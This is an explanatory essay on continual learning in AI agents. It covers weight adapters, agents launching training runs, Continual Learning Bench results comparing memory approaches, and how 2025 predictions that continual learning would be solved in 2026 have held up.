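For an agent to hold its plan in its own weights, someone would have to train it on its own work, keep the resulting weights for that agent, and repeat the training often enough to keep the plan current. The parts exist separately. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, and each adapter needs about as much memory as one short iPhone video, according to Transformer. A customer could train an adapter on an agent's logs. Cursor is looking at versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A version for one organisation would store its coding habits but probably not its current plans.

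Agents are also becoming able to do some of the training themselves. In OpenAI's October figures, they completed without help 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. The self-training agents that Shao and colleagues tested had already learned from their own attempts. To retrain itself, an agent that can launch a training run still needs access to its own weights, computing power, and a harness that will load the new version, all of which a company controls unless its security fails.

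The evidence on this question is therefore mostly indirect. The products described here don't store plans in weights, and the adapter experiments in the earlier section on weights show a practical reason: a text log takes less compute and is more exact. But a company could train private adapters for its own agents without telling anyone, and outsiders might be unable to distinguish such an agent from one with good notes. The copying test could distinguish them, because without the text, an instance with the adapter would continue the project and an instance with the ordinary weights would not.

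### How much agents learn from experience

An agent with notes from its first 19 days should work better on day 20 than one starting fresh. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of this. It has six kinds of task, including software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker. Each is a sequence of problems that share some structure, which the agent can discover only by working on them.

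One task is almost a small version of the migration. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may use up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers move the database, giving tables new names and columns new formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

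A capable model might do well here without learning anything. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem:

normalised gain = (r_sf − r_sl) / (r_max − r_sl)

Here r_sf is the average reward with experience, r_sl is the average without it, and r_max is the highest possible reward. If an agent scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system's gain was about the same. The table shows seven of the twelve systems tested.

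| How the system keeps experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Mem0, which retrieves extracted memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
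| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepads and ACE with these two models, but Mem0 matched the full history on gain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history, at 9.4% against 6.2%. Many of the margins of error also overlap, including those of the top two systems.

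Results varied widely between tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 had the full history, experience clearly helped it forecast sales and map radio transmitters, some of which stay silent for long periods. Experience made little difference in poker, the software task or drawing conclusions from medical studies, where accidental correlations seemed to mislead every system. Claude Code did better than any full-history system on the sales and database tasks, with gains of 65.1% and 43.6%.

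Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The study measured this rigidity by splitting each gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent has only its old experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain after that, once new feedback arrives. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. By contrast, GPT-5.4 with its full history improved almost entirely through repeated exposure to the same conditions, and it lost the benefit when they changed.

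This supports keeping both a short file and recent history for the migration. The file remains more useful when the work enters a new phase, and the history helps the agent adapt within a phase. It also suggests that someone should check the first lessons an agent writes down, since the agent may not revise them when later evidence contradicts them.

The benchmark doesn't show whether learning in context or in weights works better, because every system tested learned through text. Its sequences are also short, with at most 90 problems. A full history that fits in the context window at that length might not fit after six months of work. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

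Other researchers have adopted the same basic comparison. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five sequences of 100 subtasks, lets them edit a collection of saved skills after each subtask, and compares their results with those of agents that do every subtask independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research, where the question is whether past projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how good its final solution is. It also describes AgentCL, which uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine what they learned from different tasks. SEA-Eval, one of the benchmarks that *Continual Learning Exam* reviews, also counts the tokens an agent uses, because an experienced agent may reach the same answer with less work, which success rates alone can miss.

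### Predictions that 2026 would solve it

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel had argued in June 2025 that it was a major obstacle that would take more than a few years to overcome, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Transformer, which collected these views, also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought developers only had to keep scaling up existing systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

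With a few weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction has come true only on a generous reading of "satisfying". Agents use saved text well enough to run long projects, and Cursor has shown that a company can update a working agent's weights several times a day without obvious damage. But that agent, Composer, learns what its users have in common, rather than learning one person's job as a personal assistant would. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, agents that tried to learn a job through text captured about a quarter of the available improvement.

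Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, is perhaps the most direct candidate for a solution. It runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. Like test-time training, Titans shows that weights can change during use. It is much harder to say whether such a module could keep track of a month-long project, including its exceptions and cancelled steps.

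Lambert's position has held up better in one respect. Agents became far more useful in 2026 although most of them had fixed weights, so the lack of continual learning was less of a barrier than Patel expected. But if the benchmarks are a fair guide, agents do not yet learn in a way that is indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that models without continual learning could still transform the world, which is the safest prediction of the group because it doesn't depend on anyone solving the problem.
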